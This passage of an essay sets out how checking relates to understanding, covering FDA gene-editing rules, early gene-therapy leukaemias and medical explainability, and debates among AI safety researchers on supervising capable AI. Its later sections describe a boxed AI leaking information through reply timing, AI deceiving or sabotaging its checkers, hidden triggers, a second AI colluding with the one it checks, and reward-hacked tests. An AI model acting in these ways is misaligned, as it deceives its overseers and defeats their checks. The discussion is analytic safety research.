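The October draft turns this into a procedure. MichBio, a Michigan industry association, explains in *FDA Proposes a Path for Personalized Gene Editing* that the developer would define an "Individualized Feature Space", a set of limits on what may vary. The limits might allow changes to the guide's sequence but not to the particle. The agency would treat a new version within those limits as a manufacturing change to an approved product. The developer would need approval before widening the limits, and might need a new licence for a change that brought significant new risks.

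This is the same reasoning as counting patients who took a related drug, but it is better justified because the developer knows which parts are identical. Suppose doctors treat 100 patients, each with a different guide, and the particles cause no serious harm. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of about 3% on the rate of such harm. But each guide has been in only one patient, so the verifier learns very little from these patients about harm caused by a particular guide, and has to rely on the search for unintended edits instead.

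A guide may also work well in laboratory tests but correct too few cells in a sick liver, and MichBio notes that the October draft does not establish that laboratory results predict how patients will do. Even harms from the shared parts can take hundreds of patients to appear. By autumn 2025, Intellia had given nex-z, another gene editor that travels to the liver in fat particles, to more than 450 people. One of them then developed severe liver damage and later died.

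### The leukaemias in early gene therapy trials

An off-target search finds only the kinds of damage it was designed to detect. The best warning about what else can happen comes from trials, begun in Paris in 1999 and London in 2001, that treated 20 boys with SCID-X1. Children with this inherited disease have almost no immune system and usually die in infancy without treatment.

The doctors took blood-forming cells from each boy's bone marrow, used a modified virus to insert a working copy of the gene, and returned the cells. The mechanism was clear, and the treatment gave most of the boys a functioning immune system. But between two and six years later, five of the 20 developed leukaemia. Four recovered after chemotherapy and one died.

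The virus had inserted the new gene at unpredictable places in the boys' DNA. In four of the five, it had landed near LMO2, a gene that can drive leukaemia, and a strong switch in the viral DNA had turned LMO2 on. Cells with this insertion multiplied, gained further mutations and became cancerous.

Researchers had known about this danger before the trials. They had seen viruses cause leukaemia in mice in the same way. But the modified virus could not reproduce, so each cell would receive only a few insertions, and they thought the risk was very small. A rough calculation suggests why it was not. Suppose a boy received 10 million modified cells with one random insertion each, and any insertion within a stretch of 100,000 letters could activate LMO2. The expected number of dangerous insertions would be

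10,000,000 × 100,000 / 3,100,000,000 ≈ 320

Some cells would therefore almost certainly have the insertion. Researchers knew from the mechanism that such a cell could become a cancer, but nobody could reliably estimate how likely that was in a child with this disease.

The risk also varied greatly between diseases. In a German trial of a similar virus for Wiskott–Aldrich syndrome, another immune deficiency, seven of ten boys developed leukaemia within about five years. Doctors had treated a third immune deficiency, ADA-SCID, with the same general method for about two decades before the first case of leukaemia in a treated child, reported in 2020. Knowing how the virus could cause cancer was not enough to predict these differences.

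It did help researchers design safer viruses. They removed the strong viral switch and moved to a different family of viruses that tends to insert DNA in less dangerous places. Later SCID-X1 trials with these viruses have had much better safety records. But Skysona, a treatment for a rare brain disease that uses a virus from the newer family, had still led to blood cancers in 10 of 67 trial patients by August 2025.

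KJ's editor does not insert a gene, so it cannot cause cancer this way. Liver cells also divide much less than blood-forming cells, which gives a dangerous edit fewer chances to spread. These are good reasons to expect a lower risk, but they don't rule out harm through another mechanism. Researchers also had good reasons to expect a low risk before 1999.

### Fifteen years of follow-up

Regulators responded by recommending that doctors monitor patients for much longer. The FDA's 2020 guidance recommends 15 years for treatments that use viruses to insert DNA, up to 15 years for gene editors, and up to five years for treatments using viruses that mostly leave a patient's own DNA unchanged. It recommends that doctors examine patients at least once a year for the first five years. After that, doctors can contact them yearly by telephone or questionnaire, unless there is a reason to do more.

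Fifteen years of follow-up for KJ would run until 2040. The leukaemias in the SCID-X1 and Wiskott–Aldrich trials all appeared well within 15 years. A slow-growing liver cancer might take longer to appear, and harm to a patient's future children could take longer still. In its February draft, the FDA notes that developers may need to study effects on reproduction before approval, depending on where the treatment goes in the body and who receives it.

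Follow-up also protects patients less than it does with most drugs, because doctors cannot withdraw an edit the way they can stop lithium if a blood test shows kidney damage. With fialuridine, investigators could at least spare the patients who had started later. With an editor made for one child, there may be no other patients to protect, so the main benefits of follow-up are early treatment for that child and better information about the parts that other editors share.

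Those parts are a reason to combine the records of many patients. If doctors followed 300 children with different guides for 15 years and found no liver cancer, the 15-year rate for the whole group would probably be below 1%. Following one child for 15 years would provide almost no evidence about a risk that small. In the February draft, the agency encourages developers to share data and to ask patients for permission to do so. The agency also expects that it will usually require more safety data after approval, because there will be so little beforehand.

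### Is a plausible mechanism enough?

Critics can point out that plausible mechanisms are often wrong. For example, some heart drugs suppressed extra beats but increased deaths. Defenders reply that the framework covers a different kind of disease. Nobody had shown that the extra heartbeats caused the deaths, whereas a missing enzyme causes CPS1 deficiency. Untreated patients also deteriorate in a known way, so doctors are more likely to notice if the treatment fails.

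A treatment that targets the known cause of a disease may still not help. A single faulty gene causes Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder, by producing a harmful form of a protein called huntingtin. The drug tominersen lowers the amount of huntingtin. It is an antisense oligonucleotide, a short strand designed to bind to a gene's RNA, and drugs of this kind are one of the two main types of treatment in the FDA's draft. In 2021 the developers stopped giving tominersen in a trial of 791 people because patients who received it most often were doing worse than those on placebo. Huntington's disease progresses slowly and varies between patients, so the harm would have been much harder to see without a placebo group.

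The defenders' reply is therefore convincing for KJ's disease but not for every disease with a known genetic cause. A mechanism deserves much more trust when people have already lived with the result it is meant to produce. KJ's editor restores the normal gene, and his healthy parents and earlier transplant patients had already shown that a body with some working CPS1 can cope. Tominersen lowers both the harmful and the normal form of huntingtin, and no group of healthy people had shown that an adult brain tolerates this.

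It is still unclear how widely the framework will apply. Penn LDI's *Refining FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), a comment by the law and ethics scholars Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe, supports using it for treatments for one or a few patients. The February draft seems intended for such cases, because it asks developers to explain why a randomized trial is not feasible and to show that the mutation is unique to their patients. But Prasad and Makary had suggested that common diseases could also qualify, and Tracy Beth Høeg, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said the agency would not limit it to extremely rare ones. Fernandez Lynch and Joffe worry that this could lower standards where trials are possible. In Gardner and Lim's *What the shutdown's end means for FDA* (2025), Robert Steinbrook of Public Citizen, the group that criticized the fialuridine investigators, similarly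 considers the approach appropriate for individual patients whose disease has a well-understood cause.

Patient groups have the opposite concern. Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework May Exclude Patients It Aims To Help* reports their complaint that "well-characterized natural history" is vague and may be too demanding for many rare diseases. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) agrees that many of these diseases will fall outside the framework until doctors know more about their normal course. This is a real drawback, but relaxing the requirement would remove the only comparison available without a control arm. Registries that record how patients fare before any treatment exists would help more, and doctors can start them without knowing what the treatment will be.

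The acceptable risk also depends on the alternative. A treatment with a 1 in 20 chance of causing cancer within ten years could be a reasonable choice for an infant who otherwise has an even chance of dying, but not for an adult whose disease is controlled with diet and tablets. In the SCID-X1 trials, a quarter of the boys developed leukaemia, but nearly all of them would have died without some treatment. For a common disease that already has an adequate drug, the same mechanism and the same gaps in the safety evidence would justify a trial but not approval.

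## The dispute over whether checking can replace understanding

KJ's doctors relied on understanding the disease because they could not run a trial. Researchers have disagreed for years about the opposite situation, in which people can test an answer or prove things about it but cannot explain why it works. In AI safety, they mostly argue about whether people can safely delegate work to machines more capable than themselves. In medicine and philosophy, they argue about whether a drug or a diagnostic program needs an explanation at all.

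### Is checking easier than finding?

Many plans for supervising advanced AI assume that people can evaluate an answer more easily than they could produce it. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike gives the example of a language model that writes a large program. A person reading the program would probably miss some subtle bugs. But if a second model points out a possible bug, the person can check whether it is real far more easily than they could have found it.

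John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks this principle comes from a biased selection of problems. In computer science, NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of problems it can solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ, which would mean that some solutions are easy to check but hard to find. Wentworth points out that this concerns only problems whose solutions are easy to check.

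Whether P equals NP was still unresolved in early December 2026. After the Riemann proof, the chance of an answer before 2028 rose on prediction markets from 5% to above 50% within a week, which Mowshowitz considers an overreaction. Even a proof that P and NP differ would not settle whether people can check a drug or a plan, because nobody can write "this drug is safe" as the kind of mathematical problem that P and NP contain.

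Wentworth's counterexample is the task of supplying a program that halts. Anyone can write one that prints "hello" and stops, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. For example, a good programmer could write in a day a program that calculates the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function one after another and stops if it finds one off the critical line. Until November 2026, nobody could prove whether that program would ever stop.

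Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed AI debate, replied that a checker doesn't have to accept every correct answer. If someone asks for a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall and gets one that measures 6.0000001 inches, confirming its height would take a very precise instrument, but they can just ask for a taller pile. Similarly, a checker can reject the zeta program and ask for one that obviously halts. This gives up some completeness but keeps soundness. Another participant in the discussion added that whoever wrote the program presumably had a reason to think it halts, and can supply that reason as a certificate.

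Wentworth answered that sending back unclear cases is little protection against an adversary, who will look for answers that seem clear and are wrong. Someone checking that a program is secure has to consider every possible input, because an attacker needs only one that the checker overlooked. Wentworth argues that everyday experience is misleading here because nobody expects a reviewer to catch every mistake. For example, Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the flaw, even though Kempe was not trying to fool anyone.

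Christiano replied that delegation only requires a reasonable chance of catching a fault, and that people can usually confirm a fault once someone points it out. If a critic claims a program has a security flaw but nobody can follow the argument, the critic can prove it by breaking in. Christiano also looked at entries in the Underhanded C contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that a layperson could recognize the tricks fairly quickly once someone explained them. Wentworth considers this weak evidence, because people would not notice the flaws that are hardest to recognize.

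Christiano's argument is convincing for claims that a particular fault exists, but much less so for claims that no faults remain. Suppose a program has ten serious faults and an AI critic finds each one with 90% probability. The chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Using three critics that miss faults independently would reduce that chance to about 1%. But models with similar training may well miss the same faults, just as separate teams of programmers make mistakes on the same difficult inputs.

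In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth extends the argument to shopping. He predicts that close research on almost any object in his house would reveal a defect that he would have paid to avoid but did not know to look for. For example, a portable air conditioner with a single hose blows hot air out of the room, so warm air leaks in from outside to replace it. A buyer who feels the cold air from the front has no reason to suspect a problem.

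Some readers objected that they can tell whether a bottle is watertight or a chair is comfortable without being able to make either. Wentworth replied that a badly placed chair or screen often causes a sore neck hours later, and that people may not connect the two. Others pointed out that Christiano had claimed only that checking is easier than making, not that it is easy. That is a fair correction, but a check can be easier than making and still miss a fault, as happened to the buyer of the air conditioner. Someone deciding whether to use a product they don't understand needs a check that is good enough for that decision.

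### An oracle that only proves theorems

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accepts that people could safely check some outputs of a dangerous AI, but he doubts that those outputs would be worth having. He makes this argument in a dialogue between Alice, who proposes safer and safer designs, and Bob, who looks for their weaknesses.

Alice first proposes an AI that only answers questions and is kept in a sealed chamber on the Moon. Bob objects that it could still manipulate the people who read its answers. Alice limits each answer to a few bits, and Bob points out that the AI could send extra information by varying how long it takes to reply. Alice makes the reply time constant and suggests asking which of two policies is better. Bob replies that a hostile AI could recommend the policy that makes it easier for other hostile AIs to take over.

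In Alice's final design, people choose a theorem, and the AI writes a proof from the standard axioms of set theory. A checker reads the proof and outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't, and thermite then destroys the checker. Nobody sees the proof, so the AI cannot use it to persuade or mislead anyone. If the checker is sound, the AI can produce a 1 only by supplying a valid proof. It can still withhold a proof, so a 0 provides little information.

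Bob agrees that this oracle might be safe, but calls it useless. Alice suggests asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and Bob asks how the answer would save the world. He says the oracle would put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but would put MIRI's AI research ahead by perhaps a month, because its researchers rarely know exactly which theorem they want and spend most of their effort finding the right one. When Alice proposes letting the AI suggest theorems, Bob worries that it would recommend an AI design with a hidden trap and supply a valid proof about it.

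Alice's example came true with the Lean proof of November 2026. This is good evidence that a very capable AI can deliver an important result in a form that doesn't require trusting the AI. But the procedure was much less cautious than Alice's, because dozens of people compiled code that nobody had read.

The proofs of 2026 also show that "useless" is too strong for ordinary purposes. A programmer can easily decide in advance that decompressing a file should restore the original, and a proof that it does is useful. Mathematicians have more reason to sympathize with Bob. According to Landymore, many of them doubt the value of AI proofs that nobody fully understands, because they hope to learn from a proof.

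But Bob was asking whether such proofs could prevent a catastrophe from AI, and none of the 2026 results tests that. A theorem about a powerful AI's safety would need a definition of harm and a model of the world. Nobody has either, so people cannot yet choose in advance which theorem to prove.

Yudkowsky found the Riemann proof alarming for a different reason. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he predicts that its methods will make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including building better AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium not yet enriched enough for weapons. Only a week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof around 2035. He thinks people had named the hypothesis in advance as a warning sign more often than any other challenge.

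If Yudkowsky is right, reliable checks will speed up progress in AI's abilities more than in its safety, because researchers can measure gains in a model's abilities much better than they can measure whether it is safe. The 2026 proofs support the claim that such checks speed up progress in abilities, since AI advanced very quickly in a field with an automatic checker. They are weaker evidence about how well the same methods will work where a test takes months or covers only part of the goal.

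### Plans that nobody can check in advance

A plan of action is harder to check than a theorem because its effects occur in the real world. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that no AI plan could be both powerful enough to save the world from dangerous AI and simple enough for people to check before it is carried out. He thinks an AI whose plans people fully understood in advance would be weaker than people in the field those plans concern, while a more capable AI would consider options that people don't and rely on facts they don't know.

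He compares this to showing people in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design uses laws of physics they had not discovered.

The comparison is more convincing for safety than for efficacy. If someone also supplied the electricity, a thirteenth-century householder could switch on the air conditioner and feel the cold air, but finding its harms could be much harder. Around 1930 manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons as coolants, partly because they were not flammable and were much less toxic than earlier coolants. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that these gases would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Other scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. No test of an air conditioner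 in a house could have revealed this harm. Molina and Rowland predicted it by studying how the gases would react in the atmosphere.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano calls Yudkowsky's claim probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He argues that in almost every field of research and development, checking is much easier than generating. In a later discussion, he gave several examples. Computer scientists can recognize an important new idea they would not have had themselves. Physicists can test a theory such as general relativity more easily than they could invent it. A buyer can run experiments on a quantum computer without knowing how to build one.

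Christiano also rejects the assumption that safety depends on one decisive plan. AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as progress in safety research or a convincing demonstration of a risk. He expects them to carry out large projects by combining tasks they learned separately, with quick feedback on each, so people could check the work in pieces.

Checking an answer piece by piece is harder than it seems when every piece has to be right. Wentworth imagines a company where 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product that fails if any part is faulty. If each part independently has a 99% chance of being right, the product works only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). For the product to work 99% of the time, each part needs a 99.99% chance of being right. Wentworth adds that workers may not be able to tell whose part caused a failure.

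Christiano's view therefore applies better to research than to a single irreversible action. Researchers can repeat an experiment, and later work often exposes a mistake before it does much damage. Someone who releases a new organism or hands control of a power grid to an AI may not get a second attempt.

### When the maker wants to pass the test

Christiano's examples also come mostly from people who were trying to make something that works. The checker's task changes when the maker wants something harmful to pass the check.

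A molecule found by chance, such as lithium, was not designed to pass a clinical trial, so it acts the same way in a trial as in ordinary use if the patients and doses are alike. But a hostile designer who knew that a trial would last 12 weeks could choose a molecule that causes harm in the second year. If the trial excluded people taking diuretics, the designer could choose one that is dangerous only in combination with diuretics.

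Manufacturers have cheated tests without using AI. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could recognize an official emissions test and reduce pollution during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped expose the problem by measuring exhaust while driving on ordinary roads, without reading the software.

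More laboratory tests would not have helped, because the rule of three assumes that the tests match the conditions of use. Investigators testing a drug found by chance can support that assumption by recruiting patients like those who will take it. A hostile maker will try to make the assumption false, so the checker has to prevent the deliverable from distinguishing a test from real use. The road measurements came closer to doing this, as did the hidden coin toss in the cola test.

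Realistic tests may still miss a fault that only a secret input triggers. Suppose a program misbehaves only when it receives one particular 64-bit number. A tester who tried a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all, but an attacker who knows the number needs only one attempt. Cryptographic theory shows that, under standard assumptions, a maker can hide some faults so well that no feasible amount of testing will find them.

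Releasing a program to a few users first might not protect the rest either. Treating a few patients early would probably have spared the others from fialuridine's delayed toxicity. But a program can check the date, so it could behave well for every early user and then fail for everyone on the same day.

Yudkowsky expects this problem with any sufficiently capable AI, because an AI that understands its situation can choose its outputs to deceive people. Christiano agrees that powerful AI systems might deliberately take control from humanity. But he thinks researchers can study such deception in advance, and that it is harder to make hardware that only looks useful than hardware that is useful. The second argument is stronger for efficacy than for safety, because a saboteur can supply hardware that works well but has one hidden fault, as Volkswagen's cars did.

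Even an AI that isn't hostile may, if rewarded for passing a test, find a way to pass that defeats the test's purpose, as with the C compiler that contained fixed values to satisfy its tests. Passing every test is therefore weaker evidence when the maker could see the tests and adjust the answer until it passed. Keeping some tests secret until the design is final helps prevent this, but less so if the maker can guess them.

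Certificates are much more reliable, because their soundness does not depend on an honest prover. The checker then becomes the obvious target, as the false Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture showed.

Engineers can also limit what an untrusted maker may hand over. Many websites do not let visitors post HTML, the code that makes up web pages, because it is hard to confirm that a piece of it is harmless. They offer a simpler format with few ways to cause harm instead. Alice's oracle is an extreme form of the same idea.

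Another defence is to have a second AI look for sabotage, as in the debate protocols. Yudkowsky thinks that sufficiently capable systems would cooperate instead. The AI that designs a machine could hide something in the design that benefits the AI checking it, which would give the checker a reason to approve. Nobody has shown that AI systems could make and keep such a bargain in general, but the possibility is a reason not to treat a second AI's approval as independent evidence.

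### Accuracy or explanation in medicine

Doctors choosing a treatment can usually assume that nobody designed it to deceive them. In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London used the example of medicine to argue against requiring explanations from AI. He was discussing deep learning systems that make diagnoses or predict which patients will die, often very accurately but without reasons a doctor can follow. Critics wanted hospitals to prefer simpler, more explainable programs even if they were less accurate.

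London replies that doctors already make many decisions they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium without knowing how it works. In an example he borrows from Aristotle, one person knows from experience that chicken is healthy, and another knows only the theory that lean meat is healthy. The first may give better advice, because the second may not know which meats are lean.

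Theories in medicine also have a poor record. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that it didn't. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A that were expected to protect them, but more of them got cancer and died than in the comparison group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although their developers usually had a theory of why they would work. London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice".

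The best-known case against replacing understanding with checking is a neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. In the hospital records they did die less often, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care. Using the network's predictions to decide who could go home would have endangered these patients. The researchers chose a less accurate but more transparent model in which they could correct the effect of asthma.

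London answers that the network correctly predicted who would die under standard care, but the hospital needed to know who would die without that care. He therefore argues that hospitals should approve a program only for the exact task it was tested on. He recommends testing it on data from varied settings, then running trials that compare patients' outcomes with those under standard care, and rechecking its accuracy as medical practice changes.

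This is a good answer once someone has noticed the difference between the two questions. But a test on past records would have counted the asthma prediction as a success, and a trial that let the program send patients home might have revealed the mistake only by harming them. The researchers could avoid this because they knew how doctors treated asthma patients, which is knowledge about the hospital rather than the inside of the network.

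Other philosophers have objected that an accurate program helps patients only if doctors use it well. Suppose an opaque program is right 95% of the time, but doctors ignore it in a fifth of cases and rely on their own judgement, which is right 80% of the time. Together they are right in 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80%, or 92%, of cases. An explainable program that is right 93% of the time would do better if doctors always followed it. This supports measuring the doctor and the program together, as London's trials would. But explanations may not always help, because a plausible one can also persuade a doctor to accept a wrong answer.

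### Intellectual debt

London judges one system at a time, but in *Intellectual Debt* (2019), the law professor Jonathan Zittrain considers what happens when a society accepts many answers without knowing why they work. He compares this to borrowing, because people get the benefit of an answer at once and plan to find the explanation later, as researchers did for aspirin in 1995. Zittrain doesn't think patients should refuse a life-saving drug just because nobody knows how it works, but he thinks the debt grows as society accepts more unexplained answers.

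One danger is that people cannot predict how an unexplained system will handle unusual cases. In the 2022 version of the essay, Zittrain describes how MIT students changed a photograph of a cat so slightly that it looked the same to a person, yet Google's image recognition software identified it as guacamole. They also made a plastic turtle that the software classified as a rifle from every angle. The software had been very accurate on ordinary pictures, so people had no reason to expect these errors from its record.

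Combinations of drugs pose another danger. A thousand drugs make 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three, so nobody can run a trial of each. Knowledge of mechanisms can greatly reduce the work. If ten liver enzymes break down most drugs, testing every drug against every enzyme would take 10,000 laboratory experiments. The results would show which pairs compete for the same enzyme and deserve closer study, though they would not reveal other kinds of interactions.

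Zittrain also describes two booksellers on Amazon whose software set prices automatically. Each day, one set its price at 99.83% of the other's, and the other set its price at 127.059% of the first's. Each round therefore multiplied the price by

0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268

At that rate, a $100 book reaches $1.7 million in about 41 days. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found an ordinary book about flies on sale for roughly that price.

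This example partly undermines Zittrain's argument. Both sellers presumably understood their own rules, but neither had considered how the two would interact. Explaining each system separately would not have prevented the problem, because understanding helps with combinations only if someone uses it to study the combination. A simple limit on the price would have prevented it.

Zittrain's third concern is that companies may be satisfied with answers and stop looking for theories. When a theory fails, people at least learn that something has changed, but an unexplained system may become inaccurate without anyone noticing. He proposes a public "balance sheet" that records where society relies on unexplained answers. Companies with widely used systems might have to deposit their data and algorithms where academics could study them. Researchers could then look for explanations where a failure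 would do the most harm and skip low-risk uses such as AI-generated pizza recipes.

### Does a causal claim need a mechanism?

Philosophers of medicine have argued about the more basic question of whether a correlation alone can ever establish that a drug works. In 2007 Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed that doctors normally need evidence both that the supposed cause and effect are correlated, even after allowing for other factors, and that some mechanism connecting them accounts for the correlation.

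Their main reason is that correlations can have many explanations besides causation. Coeliac disease and HIV, for example, both became more common over the same period for unrelated reasons. *Establishing causal claims in medicine* (Williamson, 2019) also discusses mobile phones and cancer. A large international study found more of certain cancers among people who spent the most time on calls, and a large Swedish study had similar results. But the evidence for a mechanism was weak, so the International Agency for Research on Cancer considered chance or bias the most likely explanation, though it did not rule out a causal link.

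The thesis seems to conflict with evidence-based medicine, a movement that asks doctors to base decisions on the best current evidence and ranks types of evidence to help them. Its rankings put clinical studies well above other research on mechanisms. One ranking from a New York medical school placed animal and laboratory research below expert opinion. Defenders of the movement, such as the philosopher Jeremy Howick, point out that reasoning from mechanisms has often misled doctors, as it did with the heart drugs in CAST.

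Some philosophers share their doubts. In *Inferring causation in epidemiology* (2011), Alex Broadbent discusses the "black box stance", the view that researchers can infer causes from their evidence without worrying about mechanisms. Broadbent thinks it is a bad method to accept a cause only after someone has identified the mechanism. Another critic argues that researchers need at least one of the two kinds of evidence, but that either can be enough.

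Much of the conflict disappears once the thesis is stated precisely. Williamson requires evidence that a mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details, and accepts clinical trials as one source of that evidence. If several well-run trials agree, and chance and bias are unlikely explanations, something about lithium must be preventing relapses, even if nobody can say what. On this reading, doctors can establish that a drug works without knowing how.

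The weaker thesis is more plausible, but it requires less than its name suggests. If good trials can supply both kinds of evidence, a regulator who relies on good trials already satisfies it. The thesis matters more when the studies are weak, as with mobile phones, or when doctors want to apply a result to a new group. Williamson argues that evidence about mechanisms is especially useful for applying results to new groups. The fialuridine investigators lacked such evidence when they relied on results from mice.

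The standard of proof is different for harms. Williamson distinguishes establishing a cause from acting on a suspicion as a precaution, which can be reasonable when waiting would be harmful. The FDA's 1971 warning about diethylstilbestrol is an example, because waiting to learn the mechanism would have exposed more children to the drug.
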